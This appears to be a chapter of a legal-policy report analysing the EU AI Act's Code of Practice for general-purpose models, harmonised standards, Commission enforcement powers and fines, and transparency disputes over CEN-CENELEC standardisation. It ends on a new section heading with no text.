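It is understandable to think the Code gives providers a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and has little reason to pursue a provider that follows it in full. The difference would matter if the evidence were evenly balanced. A provider with a presumption should then win because the Commission would have failed to rebut it, whereas a provider relying on the Code could not count on winning because it must demonstrate compliance.

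After concluding that the Code covers the relevant duties, the Commission would probably find it awkward to argue that a provider had followed every measure and still broken the law. A dispute would more likely be about whether the provider had followed the Code. Many of its measures require what is "appropriate", so the parties could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the provider had done what the Code requires.

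It is also unclear when providers must stop relying on the Code. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow reliance until a standard "is published", whereas under Article 40 the presumption of conformity applies only once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal. If CEN published a standard in January and the Commission cited it in October, a literal reading would leave providers unable to rely on either the Code or the standard for nine months. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, so it makes more sense to read "published" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2) as also referring to the Official Journal. By the same logic, a standard that covered only cybersecurity should end reliance on the Code only for cybersecurity.

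### Alternative adequate means

A provider can comply without the Code or a standard, but it must then "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission expects such a provider to explain why its means are adequate. The Act doesn't define "adequate" or list what the provider has to submit.

The Code is the obvious benchmark because the Commission has already found it adequate. A provider might go through the Safety and Security chapter measure by measure, noting where it follows the measure, where it does something else, and why its alternative is just as effective. For example, it could replace outside evaluators with a permanent internal testing team and try to show that the team is equally independent. It would have to justify that substitution, whereas a signatory that appointed suitable outsiders would just point to the measure.

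A company could even copy the whole chapter into its own procedures without signing. It would not get the treatment the Commission reserves for signatories, but it could later drop a measure without breaking a public commitment.

This rule is carelessly drafted. It applies to providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, it covers every provider today, including all the code's signatories, because there is no standard to comply with. The rule only makes sense if it applies to providers who do neither. Those providers "shall" demonstrate adequate means, so a company that refused to present any case would arguably break the Act by that refusal alone.

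### What makes a code "approved"?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to an "approved" code of practice, but the original Act did not make clear what counted as approval. Article 56(6) contained two procedures. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish their assessment. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that must involve a committee of member states.

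The legal effect of signing the Code depended on which procedure counted as approval. The Commission never adopted an implementing act for it. If approval required one, the Code was not approved, and every signatory would have had to show alternative adequate means of compliance, as would companies that refused to sign.

The wording suggested that an implementing act was needed, because only that procedure used the verb "approve". For a time, the Commission's published answers about the Code supported this reading, but in its guidelines of July 2025 the Commission treated an adequacy assessment as enough. The AI Office and the Board published their positive assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply.

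The Commission's later view seems the better one, since the alternative would have made the adequacy assessment almost pointless. A code of practice has a modest legal effect, so a modest procedure should be enough to trigger it, leaving the formal act for the stronger effect of general validity. Similarly, under EU data protection law, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission can then give it general validity in a separate step.

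Nobody established what general validity would have meant. On one reading, the Code would have become the only way for any company, signatory or not, to demonstrate compliance. Companies could no longer have proposed alternatives, so the voluntary Code would have been close to compulsory.

The 2026 amendment replaced Article 56(6) and ended most of this dispute.

| | Original Act | Since the 2026 amendment |
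|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code is adequate | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| General validity | Possible through an implementing act | Abolished |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | Possible in certain cases | Still possible in certain cases |

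The word "approved" is still in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but Article 56 no longer contains a separate approval procedure. The only thing the word can sensibly refer to now is a positive adequacy assessment. The European Union preamble supports this reading, since it provides that companies should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (It cites Article 54(2) as one of the provisions that allow this, but that paragraph deals with companies' representatives in the EU. Article 55(2) must be the one it means.)

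The amendment also reduced the member states' influence. The Board used to make the assessment jointly with the AI Office and now gives an opinion, and the member states lost the committee stage that an implementing act would have involved. Moving the assessment from the AI Office to the Commission changed little, because the two are the same body in law.

The Commission can still adopt common rules because the amendment did not change Article 56(9). These rules are binding and cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission can adopt them if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate. Unlike the article on common specifications, Article 56(9) mentions no presumption of conformity.

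The Code was ready in time, so only a finding of inadequacy could now lead to common rules. It is debatable whether a finding made years later would count, because the August 2025 deadline comes at the start of the sentence and could apply to both conditions. It probably would count, since Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and that duty would have little force if the Commission could not act on a bad result. If a later finding does count, the Commission can still threaten to replace a failing code with its own rules.

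### What a provider gains by signing

The Code has a fairly small legal advantage over other means of demonstrating compliance. Most of the incentive to sign comes from how the Commission has chosen to supervise providers.

When a provider adheres to an adequate code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on monitoring that adherence, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A signatory therefore knows roughly what the AI Office will ask about. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also promises signatories a lower administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. Signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. A company outside the taskforce has less say in how the AI Office interprets the vaguer measures.

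A provider that has not signed the code has to explain from scratch how it intends to comply, and the European Commission lists this report among the documents that providers should submit. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, issued in July 2025, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information. The AI Office has a practical reason to ask, since it has no agreed description of what such a company does. But the requests also put pressure on companies to sign, because each one takes up lawyers' and engineers' time.

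Signing a code of practice can also reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets the amount, and under the guidelines, commitments that a provider has carried out may count as a mitigating factor. The article doesn't require a reduction, and a company that knowingly ignored its public commitment would be unlikely to get a lower fine for having made it.

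Signatories had another advantage in the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. If they had not yet implemented every commitment, the European Commission would treat them as acting in good faith rather than as having broken the Code.

These benefits depend on guidelines that do not bind the courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means, and it could interpret a duty more strictly or more loosely than the Commission does. Signing also makes it easier for the AI Office to notice when a signatory falls short, because the Code turns general duties into specific commitments. Breaking a commitment isn't automatically a breach of the Act, since fines apply to infringements of the Act and the Code isn't part of it. But the signatory would lose its evidence of compliance on that point and would have to show compliance another way.

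### Partial signature and refusal

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the Commission expects it to show through alternative adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The legal basis for signing only part of the Code is weak. Article 56(7) allows providers of models without systemic risk to limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53. xAI did the reverse by signing only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. If the Code is a single document, signing one chapter might not count as adhering to it. The Commission avoids this problem by treating the three chapters, which were written separately, as documents that a company can adopt individually. A court is unlikely to review that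 practice soon, because a company that benefits from partial signature has no reason to challenge it.

A company that objects to one part of the Code can reasonably sign only the rest. Partial signature also lets a company choose the chapters it finds easiest to follow, although the one chapter xAI signed is the most demanding of the three.

Meta refused to sign any chapter of the Code. When announcing this in July 2025, it argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's statutory duties are unchanged, but it must show alternative adequate means of complying with all of them. Meta and xAI are therefore in the same position on copyright but not on systemic risk, where xAI can use the Code's measures as evidence and Meta has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

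Meta's complaint about uncertainty is partly right, because the Code often relies on words like "appropriate". But a company that refuses to sign still faces uncertainty, since it has to meet Article 55, which is vaguer than the Code, and satisfy a test of adequacy that nobody has defined. Refusing makes more sense as a way to avoid particular measures that a company considers excessive.

### The Commission's powers

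The Commission's powers apply to all providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they have signed a code of practice. The powers form a rough sequence, but the Commission can skip steps.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it sends a formal request. A company can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

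If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This power is important for the quality of assessment because it lets the regulator check a company's test results against its own.

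Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to serious and substantiated concern;
- restriction of the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall from the market.

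The Commission's power to request compliance does not cover Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to make a provider redo a poor risk assessment. It has to show serious concern about the risk, restrict the model, or fine the provider for the breach instead. During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer binding. A company facing a fine might well agree to repeat its tests in such a settlement.

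Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the relevant rules, failed to comply with a requested measure or withheld access to its model. As Stan points out, refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, so the Commission does not need to prove that the provider was hiding a breach. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

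| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The Commission can therefore fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion at most €300 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed amount sets the maximum, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its revenue. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, shows that Article 99 limits small companies' fines under the rules for AI systems to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such provision for models. A small model developer would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

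Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The requirement of intention or negligence makes standards and codes useful in another way, which the Act doesn't spell out. A provider that broke a duty despite carefully following a cited standard, or a code that the Commission had found adequate, could argue that it took reasonable care. A provider using its own methods could make the same argument, but with less official support.

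### Contracts and private claims

A presumption of conformity binds the authorities that enforce the Act, but it doesn't necessarily decide a dispute between a provider and its customer. The leading judgment, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (case C-613/14, 2016), concerned building materials.

James Elliott, an Irish construction company, bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. After the company finished the building, cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. James Elliott sued for breach of contract. Irish law implied a term into the sale that the goods must be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. The stone fell under a harmonised European standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how the standard affected the claim.

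The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it, so the Court can interpret such standards. But it held that the presumption attached to the standard in this case did not bind a national court deciding whether goods were of merchantable quality under a contract, and that the standard did not dictate how the parties had to prove that the goods met the contract. The EU law behind the standard existed to let construction products move freely between countries, and it did not harmonise the law of sales.

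The same reasoning probably applies to AI models. Suppose a bank builds a customer service tool on a model, and the model leaks confidential data. If the bank sues the provider for breach of contract, the provider could show that it met a harmonised standard. A national court might treat that as useful evidence of care, but it would still have to decide what the contract required and whether the provider had done it.

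The Code should carry even less weight in such a case, because it gives no presumption even against the Commission. It remains open whether the Code is part of EU law in the way a cited standard is. The official adequacy assessment arguably makes it so, because it gives the Code a legal effect. But that effect is weaker than a standard's, and the Court in *James Elliott* attached importance to publication in the Official Journal. If the Code is not part of EU law, the Court might still have to consider its meaning when reviewing a fine, but national courts could not simply ask the Court to interpret one of the Code's measures.

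Parties can also write the Code into a contract. If a provider promises a customer that it will follow the Safety and Security chapter, breaching the chapter also breaches the contract, whatever the Commission does.

### One flaw under each route

An invented case illustrates the differences. A provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion wants to know whether its new model could help with serious cyberattacks. Its testers ask the model questions in a chat window and score the answers. They never test agentic use, in which the model carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a command line and hacking software. Customers use the model this way from the day of its release. Three months later, outside researchers find that the model can break into networks when it has such tools, whereas in a chat it could only describe how to attack them.

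Under a harmonised standard, the outcome depends on what the standard requires. If it requires agentic tests, the provider has not met it and has no presumption for its evaluation. If it expressly excludes agentic use, the presumption covers only the tests the provider ran. The case is harder if the standard's stated scope is the full evaluation of cyber risk but it requires only chat tests. The presumption then applies, and the Commission has to prove that the state of the art already included agentic testing when the provider released the model. It could probably prove this, but negligence would be much harder to prove because the provider did everything an officially recognised standard required. The Commission would also have good reason to restrict or withdraw the reference to that standard.

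**Under the Code**, the provider's position is weak. The Safety and Security chapter requires testers to use the kind of tools that users are likely to give the model, and the provider did not do this. It therefore can't use the Code as evidence of compliance and would need another reason why chat tests satisfied Article 55. The Code even makes negligence easier to prove, because it sets out what the provider should have done. The AI Office might also have noticed the problem earlier, because a signatory has to describe its evaluations in the Model Report.

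If the provider relies on alternative adequate means, it has to explain why chat tests were adequate for a model that customers would connect to tools. It never promised to follow the Code, so the Commission cannot point to a broken commitment. But the Commission can ask what the provider did that was as good as the agentic testing the Code requires. If the provider did nothing equivalent, it has failed to show adequate means. It might have had a better case if it had blocked such tools at release, or had other strong evidence that the model could not use them effectively.

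The Commission's next steps would be much the same under all three routes. It could request the test records under Article 91 and run its own agentic evaluation under Article 92. If the results raised serious concern, it could request safeguards, such as limits on the tools that customers can connect, or restrict the model's availability. If the model proved harmless even with tools, the Commission would have no basis for requesting safeguards, but it could still fine the provider for failing to evaluate the model properly. The maximum fine would be €300 million in every case. A signatory could ask for a lower fine because it had kept its other commitments, but this would be hard to argue when the fine was for breaking a commitment.

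## Who writes these texts, and why is there no harmonised standard yet?

Private standards bodies write harmonised standards, while 13 independent experts wrote the Code. General-purpose models have no harmonised standard because the Commission has never requested one. CEN and CENELEC are also behind schedule on an earlier request for standards on high-risk AI systems.

### From a request to the Official Journal

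The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to one or more of the recognised bodies, which can accept or refuse it. If CEN and CENELEC accept a request on AI, their technical committee JTC 21 drafts the standard. National standards bodies appoint the experts who do the drafting. These experts work by consensus, which in standardisation means that no important group maintains a serious objection. Not everyone has to agree, but a determined minority can hold up a draft for a long time.

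The draft then goes to public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. If the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Developing a standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), a news report on the Commission's plans for reform.

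The European Commission does not write the technical content. In February 2026 it described its role to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials, most of them from the AI Office, follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the Act to the experts and point out problems that would later lead the Commission to reject a draft.

Officials use a checklist for the final review that the Commission and the standards bodies agreed on. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the manufacturer's competence or resources.

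Much of the Code's Safety and Security chapter would fail that review. It repeatedly requires what is "appropriate", which leaves the provider a choice, and many of its measures concern the company, including who oversees risk, how qualified the testers are and how much time they get. The last criterion can't be absolute, since the Commission has also requested a standard on quality management, which covers how a company is run. Even so, turning the Code into a harmonised standard would mean rewriting it.

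### How 13 experts wrote the Code

Codes of practice were a late addition to the AI Act. Neither the Parliament nor the member states had proposed them when negotiations on the final text began. In an informal paper circulated in November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for the models behind tools like ChatGPT. They preferred compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct, which European standards could complement later. The negotiators, who met in private, apparently took the idea from this paper.

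The Act required a code of practice by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting at the end of September. The AI Office set up four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, and appointed 13 experts to chair them.

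The chairs wrote the drafts. They published a first draft of 36 pages in November 2024 and a second of 66 pages in December. The third, published in March 2025, was split into separate sections for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Participants commented in writing after each draft, and the chairs also met the AI Board and members of the European Parliament. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but only about nine months after the opening meeting.

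The AI Office selected the chairs, who were unpaid, for their expertise and independence. Most had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and universities in Canada, which is odd for a European rulebook but probably reflects where people with this expertise worked.

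Model providers had better access to the chairs than other participants did. They had separate workshops with the chairs, while everyone else met them in plenary sessions where few people could speak, though the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked. The Act partly supports this difference, because Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Providers also know their models best and are the only companies that can sign. But they are the companies the Code is meant to constrain, and the AI Office needed their signatures for the Code to matter. A provider could therefore use a workshop to ask for a measure to be weakened and threaten not to sign otherwise.

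The chairs did not need consensus, and they sometimes adopted measures that most participants opposed. This is the main reason the Code took months rather than the years that standards take.

| | Harmonised standard | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | 13 chairs appointed by the AI Office |
| Settling disagreements | Consensus, then a vote of national bodies | The chairs decide |
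| Time | Six years on average | About nine months from the opening meeting |
| Access to drafts | Restricted until public enquiry | Three drafts published |
| Official approval | The Commission cites the standard | The AI Office and the AI Board found the Code adequate |

It is hard to say who is responsible for the Code, because no single party controlled its drafting, assessment and signing. The chairs wrote it but could not give it legal effect. The AI Office organised the process, gave the chairs legal advice, published the drafts and then assessed the result together with the Board. Providers could choose whether to sign, but nobody held a formal vote on the text.

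The chairs are named on the front pages, but they signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. They therefore can't freely explain why a measure became weaker between drafts, even though readers can see the change by comparing the texts.

The AI Office wrote the template for the summary of training content itself and consulted participants on it only once, although Article 56 lists that summary among the matters a code should cover. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

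### What JTC 21 has produced

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards, M/593, in 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act. The deadline was April 2025. The Commission sent an updated request, M/613, in 2025 to match the final law.

Both requests are about high-risk systems. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request refers to the requirements for those systems in Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The request also covers quality management and the procedure for checking that a system conforms. JTC 21 is writing a guide to the whole set of standards. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes its intended readers as organisations that provide high-risk AI systems.

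In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission reports that they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and what each should include.

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays in October 2025 with what they called an exceptional package of measures. JTC 21 was to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the result of the public enquiry was positive. The committee would then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

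The Commission defended the process to the Ombudsman as open, pointing out that any stakeholder can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But under the accelerated procedure, a standard could be published with a serious flaw even if someone spotted the flaw at that stage. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers that followed it would get a presumption of conformity.

The measures had produced little by October 2026, when the first standard from the request, on quality management, came out. Its draft, prEN 18286, was already about to go to public enquiry when CEN and CENELEC announced the acceleration, so its publication is weak evidence that the small drafting group sped up the other standards. As of February 2026, the Commission had cited none of JTC 21's standards in the Official Journal, and none was finished until October.

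The delay has already changed the law. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems only once support such as harmonised standards was available. Lawmakers eventually chose fixed dates instead. A committee of volunteers and company experts can thus postpone legal duties for a whole industry by missing its deadline, which is one reason to be careful about making the duties on models depend on standards too.

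### Why the risk-management standard does not fit models

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, may not suit providers of general-purpose models because it supports Article 9 of the Act, which is built around a system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider has specified, including its context and conditions. The provider identifies the risks of using the system for that purpose and of misuse it can reasonably foresee, and tests the system against measures and thresholds that suit the purpose.

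Suppose a provider develops a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The provider can tell from the program's purpose who could be harmed (the applicants) and how (a qualified person is rejected unfairly). It decides beforehand that the shares of qualified men and qualified women wrongly rejected may differ by at most one percentage point. It then runs the program on 10,000 old applications that experts have judged. The program wrongly rejects 4% of the qualified men and 7% of the qualified women, so it fails. The provider can then fix it and run the same test again. The provider can also list foreseeable misuses fairly easily, such as an employer using the program to decide on promotions.

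A general-purpose model could rank the same applicants, but its provider doesn't know which employers will use it that way, what instructions they will write or whether a person will check the results. The same model will also write software, answer questions about chemistry and talk to lonely people. This means there is no single group of affected people or error rate to measure, and a threshold that suits one use may make no sense for another.

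The Code avoids this problem by starting from the harm. A provider asks whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack, identifies the abilities this would take, and tests for them regardless of the model's intended use. The provider of the warehouse program can count how often it has treated people unfairly, but there is no comparable record of attempted biological attacks against which to check a model. The assessment therefore has to rely on scenarios and on tests of individual steps in an attack, and experts disagree about how much those tests reveal.

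A provider of a general-purpose AI model could still use parts of a risk-management standard. Like any provider, it needs to identify risks, estimate them, reduce them, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keep records of each step, so it could use the same sequence and vocabulary. It would need different tests and thresholds, which the Act does not specify.

The two kinds of assessment are also linked in practice. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to manage the tool's risks under the rules for high-risk systems, and it can do that only if the model's provider has told it enough about how the model behaves. Ensuring that it gets this information is one purpose of the documentation duties in Article 53.

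### Should the Commission request a standard for models?

Article 40 of the Act directs the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems without undue delay. It also directs the Commission to request standards on the duties of model providers "as applicable", which gives the Commission some freedom over whether and when to request them. By October 2026 it had not requested the standards for model providers.

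In a response to the EU's single market strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) argued that harmonised standards should come before common specifications or codes of practice. They warned that common specifications written outside the recognised system can be less transparent and less practical, because they are less likely to reflect the views of all the independent experts. The two organisations have an interest in this order, since they write the standards. The Code also compares well with JTC 21 on transparency, because the public could read three drafts of it.

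The main reason to wait is that nobody has settled how to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Tests of dangerous abilities often don't produce the clear, repeatable results that a harmonised standard needs, because the results depend so much on the testers' effort and tools. If JTC 21 wrote today's methods into a standard, they could be out of date before the standard was published.

A poor standard could do more damage than a poor code, because the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity whenever a provider followed an obsolete test. The AI Office expects to review the Code at least every two years. A new standard would also need many of the same people who are late with the standards for high-risk systems.

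However, the time it takes to develop a standard is a reason to start early. If the Commission made a request at the beginning of 2027, a standard that took the average six years would arrive in 2033. By comparison, ChatGPT had been available for only four years in November 2026. If the Commission waits until evaluation methods are mature before making a request, providers will have to rely on the Code, or on their own alternatives, for most of another decade.

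The Code's weaker legal effect is another reason to start work on a standard. Companies that followed a standard would be presumed to comply, whether or not they had signed the Code. A standard would also ease the pressure to sign the Code, which is supposed to be voluntary.

A request would also make common specifications possible as a fallback, if the standards bodies refused it or failed to deliver a suitable standard.

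The Commission would probably do better to request standards only for the parts that are already settled. Much of the Code's list of security protections could become testable requirements without much research. Forms for reporting incidents and documenting evaluations could also be standardised, which would make companies easier to compare. The tests for dangerous abilities and the question of how much risk is acceptable could stay in the Code until the methods improve. A provider that followed the standards would then be presumed to comply on security and reporting, but would still have to demonstrate compliance on the rest.

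Under this approach, providers might concentrate on the parts that carry a presumption of conformity and neglect the harder ones. The Commission would need to state clearly that a partial standard covers only part of Article 55.

### What ISO/IEC standards could supply

JTC 21 can build on existing work. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI that has been publishing standards for years. ISO/IEC 22989 defines common terms, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives organisations guidance on managing AI risks. A European standard for models could borrow the terms from the first and the general procedure from the second. But neither covers how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, or what test results should stop a provider from releasing it.

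The European Commission objected to ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known candidate, under the quality management rules for high-risk systems. The objection applies to models too, because an organisation that manages its own risks well may still sell a model that endangers other people.

The standard could still help with the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility, which concerns how a company organises itself. A provider with a working management system already has internal audits, a routine for correcting mistakes and people responsible for particular risks. It would then have to extend that system to cover dangers to the public.

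### Industry influence and secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that investigates corporate lobbying, has accused large technology companies of dominating JTC 21. In its questions, which appear in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it complained that the process had no minutes or list of participants, and that the experts had to follow extensive confidentiality rules, even though they were writing what would become part of EU law.

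The Commission replied that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and is part of the code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC present at the start of each meeting. But the same code bars participants from revealing others' identity or affiliation without their consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. A further rule is that working documents should not be shared outside the participating bodies.

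In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups.

In response to the charge that industry dominates the work, the European Commission cited a survey launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also argued that industry should be central to the work because drafting takes technical knowledge and companies are the main users of standards.

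The survey is weak evidence. It was a questionnaire, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own. The experts' platform lists which national body appointed each person but not who employs them. "Independents" may include consultants, and Corporate Europe Observatory specifically wanted to know who their clients were. A headcount is also a poor guide to who does the writing. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on a draft will usually have more influence than an academic who attends a monthly meeting. But Corporate Europe Observatory can't prove its case either without the list of affiliations it is asking for.

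Some of the organisations that represent other interests have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS seems mostly to observe.

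The EU pays towards their work, but the sums are small for organisations that have to cover every kind of product.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU funding a year, for all standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of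 suggestions. She published this request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to do anything. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, so the Commission can't simply order them to open their meetings. It probably has most influence over them through its standardisation request. The current request already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. In a future request for standards on general-purpose models, the Commission could also ask for a list of participants and their employers.

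### Who may read a standard?

Standards bodies get part of their funding from selling their standards, so a company may have to pay to find out how to comply with the law. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice limited this practice in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

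The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, as it had held in *James Elliott*. Under the rule of law, people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The Court therefore found that the public interest in disclosing the standards overrode any commercial interests.

If the Commission cites a standard on AI, anyone should therefore be able to get it from the Commission for free. But the Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference is in the Official Journal. It also maintains that it must refuse to release these documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

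In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman read the judgment more cautiously, pointing out that the Court took no position on whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. That reading seems right. The Commission has a good argument that an unfinished draft is not law, but the public may still have a strong interest in how a private committee arrived at a text that later became law. Publishing a list of names also seems less likely to harm sales than publishing the text of a standard.

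Free access has created a problem with international standards, because ISO and IEC sell their standards too, and a European standard may reproduce their text. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that copyright restrictions have kept some standards from reaching the Commission and that the dispute is unresolved. Any standard for general-purpose models that copied ISO/IEC text would run into the same dispute. The Code avoids this problem because the Commission publishes it free of charge.

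### The proposed standardisation regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists the system's difficulties as uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, disputes over common specifications and access to standards, and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies such as software.

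The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. Providers could use interim documents to help show conformity until the full standard was ready, and the Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

The Commission could also turn to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary from a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, calls this perhaps the most important change, because organisations without official recognition develop many of the leading software standards. For general-purpose AI, the Commission could ask a body that already has specialists in testing models, instead of adding to JTC 21's backlog. Such a body would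 probably be no more independent of the model providers, since so many of those specialists work for them.

Interim documents would suit general-purpose models well. A short specification for incident reports or for securing a model's parameters could be useful within a year or two, while experts continued to argue about evaluations. Taking four years to produce a standard would still be slow, because one requested in early 2027 would arrive in 2031, when the Code would already have been due for at least two reviews.

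The standards bodies would have to publish a list of every stakeholder who helped develop each standard. That would meet part of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, although a list doesn't show who argued for which clause. Dedicated repositories would give the public free access to standards developed under EU law, so people would no longer need to ask the Commission for copies. The Commission also wants stronger duties to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities.

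SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026) welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized businesses. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ objects that another recent package of EU legislation contains a different procedure for common specifications. It wants the Commission to keep common specifications as a last resort, under a single set of rules.

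The European Parliament and the member states still have to examine the proposal and can change it. Even if they adopt it unchanged, the faster procedures cannot lead to a standard for general-purpose models until the Commission requests one.

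## How do laws outside the EU refer to standards for AI risk?

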